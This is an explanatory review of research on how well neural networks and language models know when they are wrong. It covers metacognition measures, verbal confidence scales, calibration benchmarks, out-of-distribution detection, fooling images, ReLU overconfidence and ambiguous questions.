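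The M-ratio doesn't work for open-ended questions such as "When was the Treaty of Tordesillas signed?" because they don't involve telling two kinds of stimulus apart, so there are no hits or false alarms from which to calculate d′. Some researchers have substituted right and wrong answers for the two kinds of stimulus. Cacioli objects that d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence against correctness, which keeps their ratio near 1 whatever the model does.

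Cacioli's alternative, adapted from work by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, uses mutual information:

meta-I = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

The denominator is your uncertainty, in bits, about whether an answer is correct, before you see its confidence. The numerator is how much seeing the confidence reduces that uncertainty on average. Model A scores 0 and Model B scores 1. Real signals score much lower than you might expect. For example, if a model is right on 90% of the more confident half of its answers and 50% of the other half, the score is only 0.17.

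The measure works for any kind of question and doesn't need signal detection theory's assumptions about the evidence. But it ignores direction, so a model that was always more confident when wrong would also score 1. Cacioli checked separately that accuracy rose with confidence.

### Cacioli's study and the faulty grader

Cacioli used this measure to test whether more accurate models also have more informative confidence, comparing four small open models with 7 to 9 billion weights each. Each model answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, two standard sets of factual questions, at each of seven temperature settings, for a total of 224,000 trials. Confidence was the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer, so the models didn't have to state how confident they were.

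Earlier versions of the paper reported that ranking the four models by accuracy gave the exact reverse of ranking them by how informative their confidence was. This suggested that answering correctly and recognizing which answers are correct might be separate abilities. However, the result depended on an automatic grader that accepted an answer only if it closely matched an entry on a list of correct names, so it often rejected replies that gave the right name inside a longer sentence. A comparison with 1,200 human judgments showed that the grader had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's.

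Cacioli changed the grader to accept an answer if a correct name appeared anywhere in it. The table shows the results on TriviaQA before and after this change.

| Model | Accuracy, old grader | Accuracy, corrected | Meta-I, old grader | Meta-I, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct | 42.7% | 56.0% | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Llama-3-Base | 42.8% | 47.8% | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 54.3% | 58.4% | 0.276 | 0.263 |
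| Gemma-2-Instruct | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.143 | 0.151 |

Mistral, the wordiest model, rose from last to third in accuracy and fell from first to third in meta-I. The rank correlation between accuracy and meta-I weakened from −1.00 to −0.80. With only four models, −0.80 is little evidence of a relationship, and on Natural Questions the correlation was 0. Cacioli no longer claims that the two measures are inversely related.

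One possible reason for Mistral's high original score is that wordy answers have a different average token probability from short ones. Its confidence might then have predicted when the grader would fail, which would have looked like knowledge of its own errors. Even the corrected grader is unreliable. Humans judged 18.4% of the answers it still rejects to be right, and this rate varies between models by a factor of 2.4.

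Other findings held up. Confidence was least informative on science and technology questions for all four models. For three of the four, raising the temperature lowered accuracy but hardly changed how informative confidence was. The models with higher meta-I also gained more from abstention. When each model answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, Llama-3-Base's accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0% and Gemma's from 62.7% to 80.1%. The four models ranked in the same order by AUROC as by meta-I, so the simpler measure would have supported the same conclusions here.

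Cacioli cautions that average token log-probability measures how fluently a model produced its answer, and that a high score doesn't imply the model "knows that it knows" in any deep sense.

### How the rating scale changes verbal confidence

The need to choose a scale further complicates verbal confidence. Dai and Wang tested six models on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and first asked for confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values made up at least 78% of its reports. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those answers were correct. GPT-5.2 reported 95 most often, and 85% of those answers were correct.

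They then changed the scale. When they told models that 60 meant no confidence and 100 meant certainty, the models mostly kept giving numbers near the top instead of spreading out over the new range, and GPT-5.2's ECE doubled from 0.08 to 0.16. On a scale from 3 to 38, 21% of the smallest model's numbers were clearly outside the range. This suggests that stated confidence partly reflects a habit of writing certain numbers. But habit can't be the whole explanation, because when Dai and Wang reversed the labels, so that the low end meant certainty, GPT-5.2's M-ratio fell only from 0.94 to 0.91.

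Dai and Wang advise using a scale from 0 to 20, which gave the lowest ECE for all six models. GPT-5.2's average fell from 0.08 to 0.05 and Gemini's from 0.15 to 0.11. But most of GPT-5.2's improvement on the general-knowledge test disappeared when each bin held the same number of answers, which weakens the evidence for this advice. It then scored 0.051 with the usual scale and 0.048 with the shorter one. The 0–20 scale also gave the best M-ratios, but Dai and Wang computed d′ from confidence and correctness, the procedure Cacioli objects to.

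### Calibration of recent models

Developers rarely publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though GPT-4's report had included some. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes a related test of factual knowledge. The test counts answers as right, wrong or withheld, and subtracts the wrong from the right. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5, because it withheld fewer answers and its wrong answers rose more than its right ones. The models don't state how confident they are, so the test can't show whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

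Independent researchers have filled some of the gap, mostly by testing models that have since been superseded. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) includes two newer models, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.6-sol gave a confidence of 90 or more to almost all its answers. In one condition, it gave 123 such answers with an average confidence of 98.5%, but 82.9% were right. Chance could shift that accuracy by about 7 percentage points in either direction, less than half the 15.6-point difference between confidence and accuracy. Fable 5's confidence ratings covered more of the scale.

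*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest, and so best, Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five models did worse, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

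One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105, about the same as the best models but with lower accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 by giving every answer 82.7% confidence. Varying its confidence improved on that by 28%. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time, so would have scored 0.208 with constant confidence, and improved on that by about half. A single volunteer can't represent people in general, but on these questions the volunteer's confidence was considerably more informative than Gemini's.

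Calibration also depends on the task. On proof tasks, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, and calls only these three models' calibration respectable. GPT-5.2 was almost perfectly calibrated at its highest confidence level, but in its worst bin its confidence and accuracy differed by 0.5.

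Results are much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. Scale AI, the data company that runs its leaderboard, asks models for their confidence and reports a root-mean-square calibration error. This measure squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. The wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces the company's figures from February 2026, which were 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 49% for GPT-5 Pro and 46% for Claude Opus 4.6. Two of these models came top in ConfidenceBench.

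This is probably because the models' confidence falls much less than their accuracy when questions get harder. Gemini was right on only 45.9% of this test. Llama 4 Maverick was right on 5.7% and had an error of 83%, about what a model would get by answering "90%" nearly every time. In Dai and Wang's experiment, 90 was the number it gave most often. Mistakes in the answer key may also make the models look more overconfident than they are. The research organization FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. A model that confidently gives the right answer to one of those questions is marked as confidently wrong.

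## Confidence on inputs unlike the training data

Most tests of calibration and discrimination use the same kind of data as the network's training, but a network in use will receive other kinds. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained on the roads of San Francisco that then has to drive through a Boston winter. Engineers call this a distribution shift. A well-calibrated network is not guaranteed to stay calibrated after a shift. Even conformal prediction, a statistical method that can guarantee that 95% of its predicted ranges contain the right answer, assumes no shift has occurred.

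Researchers call a change in the input a covariate shift if one of the network's labels is still right. For example, "cat" is still the right label for a blurred photograph of a cat. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a new class, so none of the network's labels is right. This happens if you show an aeroplane to a classifier that has learned only cats and dogs. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification*, imagine a classifier for apes and bears. It should still label an ape "ape" if the breed was missing from the training data, but it has no right label for a meerkat or a house number.

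Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also a different task from detecting errors. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories. Their network got 93.7% of the originals right, but its accuracy fell to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2 and to 37.9% at a factor of 4. If images brightened by a factor of 2 or more count as unfamiliar, a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would reject every image at a factor of 2, although the network got four out of five of them right. It would also accept all the originals, including the 6.3% that the network got wrong.

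### Fooling images

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) was an early demonstration of how badly confidence can fail. It used an evolutionary algorithm that changed images at random, showed them to a trained network, and kept an image whenever it got a higher confidence for some category than any image before it. With a network trained on handwritten digits, each run took fewer than 50 generations to produce, for every digit, images that looked like static to a person but that the network classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence.

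The researchers then tried AlexNet, a well-known network trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories. When they changed pixels independently, the median confidence was only 22% after 20,000 generations, although images for 45 categories passed 99%. Evolving regular patterns instead gave a median of 88% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs. These patterns often contained some feature of the category. For example, the "starfish" image had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water.

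Nguyen and colleagues retrained networks with an added category for fooling images, then bred new images against them. This lowered the median confidence from 88% to 12% for ImageNet, but made no difference for digits, even after 15 rounds. They also averaged the confidence of three networks with different designs, and the program still found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 of the 1,000 categories.

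They attribute this to the boundaries a classifier learns between categories, which divide up all possible images, not just realistic ones. The region labelled "starfish" can extend far beyond anything that looks like a starfish, and an image deep inside it gets high confidence because it is far from any boundary. These images came from a deliberate search, so they show that confident errors exist, but not how often they would occur with images from a camera.

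### Why confidence can rise with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a more general result. It concerns ReLU networks, a very common type, which replace every negative number in their hidden layers with 0 and leave positive numbers alone. As long as the same units stay at 0, the rest of the network only multiplies and adds, so each category's score is a linear function of the input x:

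zₖ(x) = vₖ · x + aₖ

Here vₖ is a list of slopes, one for each pixel, and aₖ is a constant. When a unit switches on or off, the slopes change. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat walls, and each region has its own slopes.

Now take an input x and multiply it by a larger and larger number α, which moves it along a straight line away from the origin. The proof has four steps:

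1. The line crosses only finitely many walls. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one can't come back to it, and there are only so many regions to visit.
2. After the last wall, the line stays in one region for good. Each score is then α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, which changes at a constant rate as α grows.
3. The category whose score rises fastest eventually takes the lead, and its lead over every other category grows without limit.
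4. Softmax takes the exponential of the scores, so the leading category's probability approaches 1.

With two categories, a lead of 1 gives a probability of 73%, a lead of 5 gives 99.3% and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%. The result holds for almost any direction, except those in which two categories tie for the fastest rise. No step in the argument depends on whether the network has seen similar inputs. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because a lead that grows without limit still does so after you divide it by the temperature T.

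The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum and you can't move arbitrarily far. So Hein and colleagues also ran experiments in which they multiplied images of random noise until the network gave 99.9% confidence. This took a median factor of 1.5 for a digit classifier and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. They then forced the pixels back into the valid range. For each of the four classifiers tested, at least 98.7% of the images still got more than 95% confidence.

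Without any scaling, the CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 94.9% on its own test photographs, 80.0% on house numbers and 82.5% on noise. Its confidence fell on unfamiliar images but was still far too high, since every answer about a house number was wrong.

Hein and colleagues also proved that some classifiers don't behave this way. In a radial basis function network, which scores an input by its distance from stored training examples, the probabilities become nearly even far from the data. The Gaussian process that did well on unfamiliar road signs is similarly sensitive to distance. For ReLU networks, they proposed a training method that adds noise images, searches near each one for the variant with the highest confidence, and trains the network to spread its probability evenly there. The CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence then fell on images that looked nothing like its training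 data, to 10% on noise, the minimum with ten categories, and to 26.3% on house numbers. Its accuracy on familiar photographs was no worse. But the method didn't help on CIFAR-100, whose small photographs of other everyday things look somewhat like the training data. Average confidence there was 76.4% both before and after.

### Calibration under increasing distortion

Covariate shifts are less extreme, and researchers can measure them in steps. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) distorted the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images in 16 ways, such as blur, at five levels of intensity each, which gave 80 distorted versions of each test set. They compared several methods of estimating uncertainty, including deep ensembles of ten networks. The table shows the median expected calibration error across the distorted versions of CIFAR-10 and the upper quartile,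 which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

| Method | Median ECE | Upper-quartile ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Every method got worse as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted and mildly distorted images, but its error rose sharply on strongly distorted ones. This makes sense because a network that makes many more mistakes on blurred images needs a larger correction than the one engineers chose on familiar examples. On a set of online advertising data, temperature scaling made the Brier score worse. Ensembles did best in most of the experiments, and ensembles of five networks gave most of the benefit.

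Ovadia and colleagues also tested classifiers on entirely different data. With a classifier of newsgroup posts, most methods gave roughly the desired ranking, with the highest uncertainty for text from another source, less for posts from newsgroups missing from the training data, and the least for posts from newsgroups it was trained on. But most digit classifiers were confident about images that weren't digits.

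The most worrying test used DNA sequences. The classifiers had learned ten classes of bacteria and correctly identified about 80% of new sequences from those ten. Ovadia and colleagues then mixed in sequences from 60 other classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

### Li and colleagues' argument

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such failures occur because the methods measure the wrong thing, not because they are poorly designed. A classifier's probabilities reflect label uncertainty, which is doubt about which known class an input belongs to. Detecting unfamiliar inputs requires a measure of OOD uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the input comes from the training distribution at all. Either can be high while the other is low. For example,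 many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network can reasonably be unsure which label to give even though the photographs are familiar. Softmax confidence and similar scores distinguished such photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

The more dangerous case is a network that is as confident on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones. Researchers trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It labelled many dogs as trucks, and its confidence in those labels was distributed almost exactly like its confidence on real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated the two. The network had learned features that distinguish trucks from cars, and the dogs shared some of them.

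Some detectors measure how far a new image's hidden state is from those of the training images, because hidden states may contain more information than the final probabilities. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and again showed it dogs. This distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, close to guessing. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so it represented them in nearly the same way.

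Li and colleagues then asked how well any method of this kind could do. For four ImageNet networks, they trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", on hidden states from images labelled as familiar or unfamiliar. An ordinary detector doesn't get these labels. On held-out images, the oracle still couldn't fully separate ImageNet photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from other categories. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one missed. But the result does suggest that the hidden states lack some of the information needed to tell the two sets apart.

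A detector may fail to use information that is present in the hidden states. Using the unfamiliar images to choose the most useful directions in the hidden states raised the distance method's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the directions that worked for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

The errors are common in practice too. Li and colleagues set a threshold at which each of 14 networks accepted 95% of familiar photographs, then counted how many unfamiliar ones also passed. With softmax confidence as the measure, an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar photographs passed across three collections.

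### The proposed remedies

Larger models handle unfamiliar inputs better. On ImageNet-OOD, the share of unfamiliar photographs that passed fell from 83% for the smallest network to 56% for the largest, a vision model pretrained on internet data. The oracle's error also shrank, but slowly, and was still over 5% for the largest model.

Ensembles are supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty, which ought to be high on new classes. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as the training data grows. If an ensemble's members were trained on unlimited photographs of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, they would agree completely, even about a photograph of a cat. Li and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a network whose final layer had a probability distribution over its weights. As they added familiar data, the network became worse at detecting unfamiliar images, until it was little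 better than an ordinary network.

This objection seems to me too strong for deep ensembles, because the demonstration varied only the last layer and every version therefore shared the same hidden states.

The members of a deep ensemble differ in every layer, and they can agree on all familiar images while disagreeing on other inputs. That would explain why Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles performed best under most distribution shifts. But Jaeger and colleagues found little sign that measures of epistemic uncertainty have a special advantage on unfamiliar inputs. Contrary to their expectation, disagreement between Monte Carlo dropout passes did no better than average entropy under distribution shift.

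Outlier exposure trains a network to assign equal probability to every class when it is given images from an unfamiliar collection. When Li and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, it improved the detection of most new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs they used as outliers. It also lowered accuracy by over 10% on covariate shifts, where the classes are familiar but the images look different. A network trained to give low confidence to unusual images will also do so when the image shows a class it was trained to recognize, such as a cat.

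Adding a "none of the above" category has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network correctly put bottles and cans in "other" but often misclassified hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

Nguyen and colleagues suggested using a model that estimates how probable an image is, so that a classifier could discount its confidence in improbable ones. Li and colleagues reply that an improbable image need not be an unfamiliar one. If half the training photographs show dogs of 1,000 breeds and half show cats of 10 breeds, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that learned the frequency of every breed would therefore rate photographs of ordinary dogs as improbable. In Li and colleagues' experiments, models that fitted the familiar data better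 were sometimes worse at detecting unfamiliar data.

### Warnings of error instead of unfamiliarity

A natural reply is that users need to know whether an answer is wrong, not whether the input is unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues and Jaeger and colleagues both argue for judging confidence by how well it identifies wrong answers. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) states the resulting goal of accepting right answers on both familiar and shifted inputs and rejecting every error, including all answers about new classes.

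The reply succeeds for covariate shifts. A network that labels a blurred cat correctly does not need to flag the image, and Li and colleagues themselves say that in many uses it is better for a network to handle a shift than to flag it. They tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs also accepted about 95% of pairs drawn from image captions. They count this as a failure, but the same three labels apply to the captions, so accepting a pair is a mistake only if BART's answer is wrong.

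Plain softmax confidence also looks much better when judged by errors. Jaeger and colleagues compared it with more elaborate methods on six image collections, measuring the share of accepted answers that were wrong, averaged over all thresholds. In one test, a network sorted images into broad categories, and the images included kinds of animal and object missing from its training data. The average share of wrong answers was 7.0% with softmax confidence and 15.8% with distances between hidden states. Softmax confidence, with or without dropout, was best or close to best on familiar data and on every kind of shift except new classes. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) likewise found softmax confidence hard to beat, and reports that methods which improve calibration or the detection of unfamiliar inputs don't necessarily detect more errors on familiar ones. *Selective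 Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) reports that existing scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs work poorly for choosing which answers to reject, and that scores based on the margin between categories work better under moderate shifts.

The reply doesn't apply to new classes. Guérin and colleagues point out that a network can never be right about a class it hasn't learned, so detecting the unfamiliar input and detecting the error are the same task. Confidently labeling a dog as a truck is a failure by either standard, and so are the confident answers about unknown bacteria.

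Even the weakest claim about self-awareness, that the signal tracks errors, depends on the inputs as well as the network. Suppose a network labels 1,000 pictures of cars and trucks, gets 950 right, and its confidence scores have an AUROC of 0.93. Suppose it then labels 500 pictures of dogs, with confidences distributed like those of its right answers. All 500 answers are wrong, and the AUROC for the full set falls to 0.54, barely better than guessing, although the network hasn't changed. Language models face a similar risk when they learn to state their confidence on some subjects and users then ask about others.

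A network could in principle contain signs that a dog is unfamiliar and fail to use them, in which case a better readout would fix the problem. But if its hidden states for dogs and cats are the same, a process that examined those states couldn't detect anything odd about the dog. A person looking at the photograph would see the mistake at once, so an outside observer can predict the network's errors on these inputs better than its own confidence does.

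## Confidence on ambiguous questions and images

A model can also be unsure about a familiar input. If a language model gives several different answers when asked the same question ten times, one possible reason is that it lacks the fact. For example, it might date the Treaty of Tordesillas sometimes to 1492 and sometimes to 1494 because it never learned the date properly. In that case, it should decline to answer or look the date up.

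The question may also have several right answers. If you ask a model ten times for an animal that lives in the desert, it might answer "camel" six times and "scorpion" four times. Both are correct, so it should just give one of them.

The question may also be underspecified, meaning it leaves out something the model needs to know. "When was that building constructed?" could refer to any building, so the model should ask which one you mean.

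Of the three cases, only the missing fact is epistemic uncertainty, because more training data would not change how many animals live in the desert or reveal which building you had in mind. Goloburda and colleagues prefer to sort the cases by what a system should do about each. They point out that aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be irreducible, yet a short question to the user can identify the building.

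### Matched questions

Goloburda and colleagues tested whether existing methods can handle all three cases. They started from general-knowledge questions that Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) had collected in *MAQA*, each with several right answers, and had GPT-5 produce three versions of every question. Annotators checked the rewrites and edited or rejected faulty ones, which left 539 triplets. A triplet about the English Civil War might look like this:

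- One right answer: "Which of the two main factions in the English Civil War fought for the king?"
- Several right answers: "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War."
- Underspecified: "Which of the two factions fought for him in that war?"

The researchers put the questions to five models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They compared 16 methods of estimating uncertainty, which used token probabilities, output consistency, a mixture of the two, or verbal confidence. GPT-5 graded the answers and agreed with a human grader at least 98% of the time. On underspecified questions, a reply counted as right only if it asked for more information, pointed out the ambiguity or declined to answer.

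Each method's score was its prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much a user gains by rejecting the most uncertain answers:

PRR = (A_method − A_random) / (A_ideal − A_random)

Each A is the area under a curve that plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected. The user rejects the most uncertain answers first for A_method, rejects answers at random for A_random, and rejects all the wrong answers first for A_ideal. If the remaining answers are 70% accurate on average with random rejection, 80% with the method and 90% with ideal rejection, the PRR is 0.5. A perfect method scores 1, one no better than random scores 0, and one that tends to reject right answers scores below 0. Goloburda and colleagues stopped the curves at 75% rejected because nobody would use a system that rejects everything.

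The table shows the average PRR across the five models for some of the methods.

| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with underspecified | All three kinds mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Output consistency | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 | 0.320 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
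| Verbal confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 methods did worse, on average, when missing knowledge wasn't the only source of uncertainty. Verbal confidence changed the most. It ranked second on questions with one right answer, with a score of 0.611, and last on questions with several, with 0.262. Mixing in underspecified questions lowered its score to 0.422.

Individual models differed widely from these averages. When several answers were right, the PRR for the probability of the whole answer hardly changed for Llama-3.1-8B (0.594 to 0.585), but it fell from 0.707 to 0.206 for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. This is probably because a small model often hasn't learned any of the right answers, so the spread in its answers still reflects that gap, while most of the spread in a large model's answers comes from there being several right ones. If so, the problem may get worse as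 models learn more.

GPT-4.1's verbal confidence had a PRR of 0.855 on questions with one right answer, the best result in the study. Its PRR fell to 0.295 on questions with several right answers and to 0.305 when underspecified questions were included. The 0.855 is uncertain, though, because GPT-4.1 got only 28 of the 539 single-answer questions wrong.

### Two opposite failures

Uncertainty measures can understate a model's knowledge when a question has several right answers. Suppose a model is asked to name a desert animal and gives each of eight correct answers a probability of 1/8. The negative log-probability of any one answer is then log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the same as for a model guessing at random among eight dates when only one is right. Measuring output consistency fails for the same reason, since a model that names a different desert animal each time looks as if it were guessing.

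Verbal confidence shouldn't fall just because a question has several correct answers. The experimenters showed each model its own answer and asked for the probability that it was correct, and whether "camel" is correct doesn't depend on how many other animals live in the desert. The sharp decline in verbal confidence is therefore surprising. The stated number may partly reflect how the model's probability is divided among the possible answers.

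A model can look sure of its answer to an underspecified question because it assumes one meaning. If you ask when *The Office* ended, it may assume you mean the American series and answer "2013" every time, with high probability, although the British original ended in 2003. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this ambiguity collapse and defines it as high entropy over the question's possible meanings with low entropy over the model's answers. Goloburda and colleagues found that uncertainty was lower on underspecified questions than on questions the models had answered wrongly.

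The models asked for clarification on at most 3.5% of the underspecified questions, and three of the five never did. However, the prompt required a reply of one short sentence containing only the answer, so the result does not show whether the models can recognize a vague question. For two of them, Qwen-2.5-14B and Llama-3.3-70B, verbal confidence was the best of the 16 methods on the mixture with underspecified questions. Their confidence ratings seem to have reflected some of the vagueness, even though the models had answered anyway. Goloburda and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and might notice the missing information sooner.

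### Why the spread of answers isn't enough

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove that part of this failure is unavoidable. They consider questions with several right answers and assume that each answer has a true probability. "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?" has one right answer, insulin, with a probability of 1. "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" has several, including metformin and sulfonylureas, and some are likelier than others. If p* is the true distribution and p is the model's, then:

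total uncertainty = H(p*) + D(p* ‖ p)

The entropy H(p*) is the aleatoric part, which comes from the question. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p* ‖ p) is the epistemic part, which measures how far the model's distribution p is from the true distribution p*.

When there is only one right answer, H(p*) is 0 and the epistemic part is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that answer. A model that spreads its probability widely can't have assigned much to the right answer, so high entropy guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. Low entropy doesn't guarantee low epistemic uncertainty, because the model may be confidently wrong, but this can't happen very often if the model is accurate on average. This is why entropy and output consistency work well on ordinary trivia tests.

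Suppose a model gives metformin and sulfonylureas 50% each. Its epistemic uncertainty is 0 if those are the true probabilities, and 1 bit if metformin is the only right answer. The model's output is the same in both cases, so its epistemic uncertainty can't be calculated from the output alone.

The proof works the same way for any number of answers, K. The true distribution might match the model's exactly, which makes the epistemic part 0. Or the only right answer might be the one the model gives the lowest probability. That probability is at most 1/K, so the epistemic part is at least log K.

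Disagreement within an ensemble has a similar problem. If one member is certain of metformin and another is certain of sulfonylureas, they disagree as much as possible, but their average matches the true 50/50 distribution. Tomov and colleagues judge the ensemble by its average, although each member is badly wrong.

To test the theory, the researchers needed the true distribution of answers to each question. They estimated it by counting how often English Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the question's subject. For example, 188 mentions supported Elsa as a princess in *Frozen* and 91 supported Anna, which gives 67% and 33%. They scored each method by how often it gave the higher uncertainty to whichever of two questions the model had more epistemic uncertainty about. As with AUROC, a score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The table shows the range over six models, or over two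 ensembles in the last row.

| Method | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA* (several) | AmbigQA* (several) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

On the most ambiguous questions, the relationship reversed for many methods, and their uncertainty estimates tended to be higher when the model was closer to the truth. The proof doesn't cover hidden states, which could contain more information than the output distribution, but the probes did little better than the other methods.

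These results are much worse than those of Goloburda and colleagues, partly because the two studies define success differently. Tomov and colleagues would attribute high epistemic uncertainty to a model that always answers "Elsa", even though that answer is never wrong, because Wikipedia also mentions Anna. It isn't obvious that a model that knows about both princesses should name them in proportion to their Wikipedia mentions. Goloburda and colleagues asked only whether the answer was right, and by that standard the methods lost about a third of their value but remained useful.

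Yang and colleagues had also found a milder effect when they asked models to list all the right answers. On general-knowledge questions, entropy predicted the errors of the small model Mistral-7B about equally well with one right answer (an AUROC of 0.690) and with several (0.687). But Llama-3-8B's highest token probability became a worse predictor, with its AUROC falling from 0.817 to 0.696.

### Detecting ambiguity separately

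A system that could detect ambiguity separately could allow for it when predicting errors. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tried this in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*. They trained a small network to predict whether a question is ambiguous and used its output to adjust a second network's prediction of errors. For example, "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" could refer to all 256 levels or to the 21 before the difficulty stops rising. The predicted chance of error for this question was 73.8% using semantic entropy alone and almost zero after the adjustment.

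With the model Qwen3-14B, the adjustment raised the PRR of semantic entropy from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA, where many questions are ambiguous, and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA. The gains were smaller when the error predictor already combined six uncertainty measures, for example from 0.555 to 0.571 on AmbigQA. Staliūnaitė and colleagues chose their settings on the same data they used to calculate these scores, so the scores may be too high.

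The ambiguity detector was weak, with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.73. It gave the Pac-Man question a 53% chance of being ambiguous and "How many lines are there in a sonnet?" a 44% chance. Yet its scores often helped more than the true labels did. On TriviaQA, the scores raised the PRR of one poor method from 0.204 to 0.568, while with the true labels it was 0.196. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that graded scores are more informative than yes-or-no labels. But the difference is so large that the scores probably also contained information about errors.

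Another way to detect ambiguity is to have a model write several clarified versions of a question, answer each one, and check whether the answers differ, as in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023). Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Answers to Interpretations* that comparing answers can mislead. A model that knows little about the subject may give the same guess for every reading, which hides the ambiguity, or give different answers to two versions that mean the same thing, which makes a clear question look ambiguous.

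Nahum and colleagues therefore use clarified versions of the question instead of answers. They have the model list these versions, group those with the same meaning, and calculate the entropy over the groups. If six of ten versions refer to the American *Office* and four to the British one, the entropy is 0.97 bits. They can also weight each reading by how plausible the model rates it.

The version with this extra step had an average AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the best answer-based method, on tests with trivia questions, questions about images and requests for database queries. The approach also used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. Simply asking the model to judge a question's ambiguity usually worked less well. But 0.633 is a poor score, and the method can't detect a reading that the model fails to list or measure what the model doesn't know.

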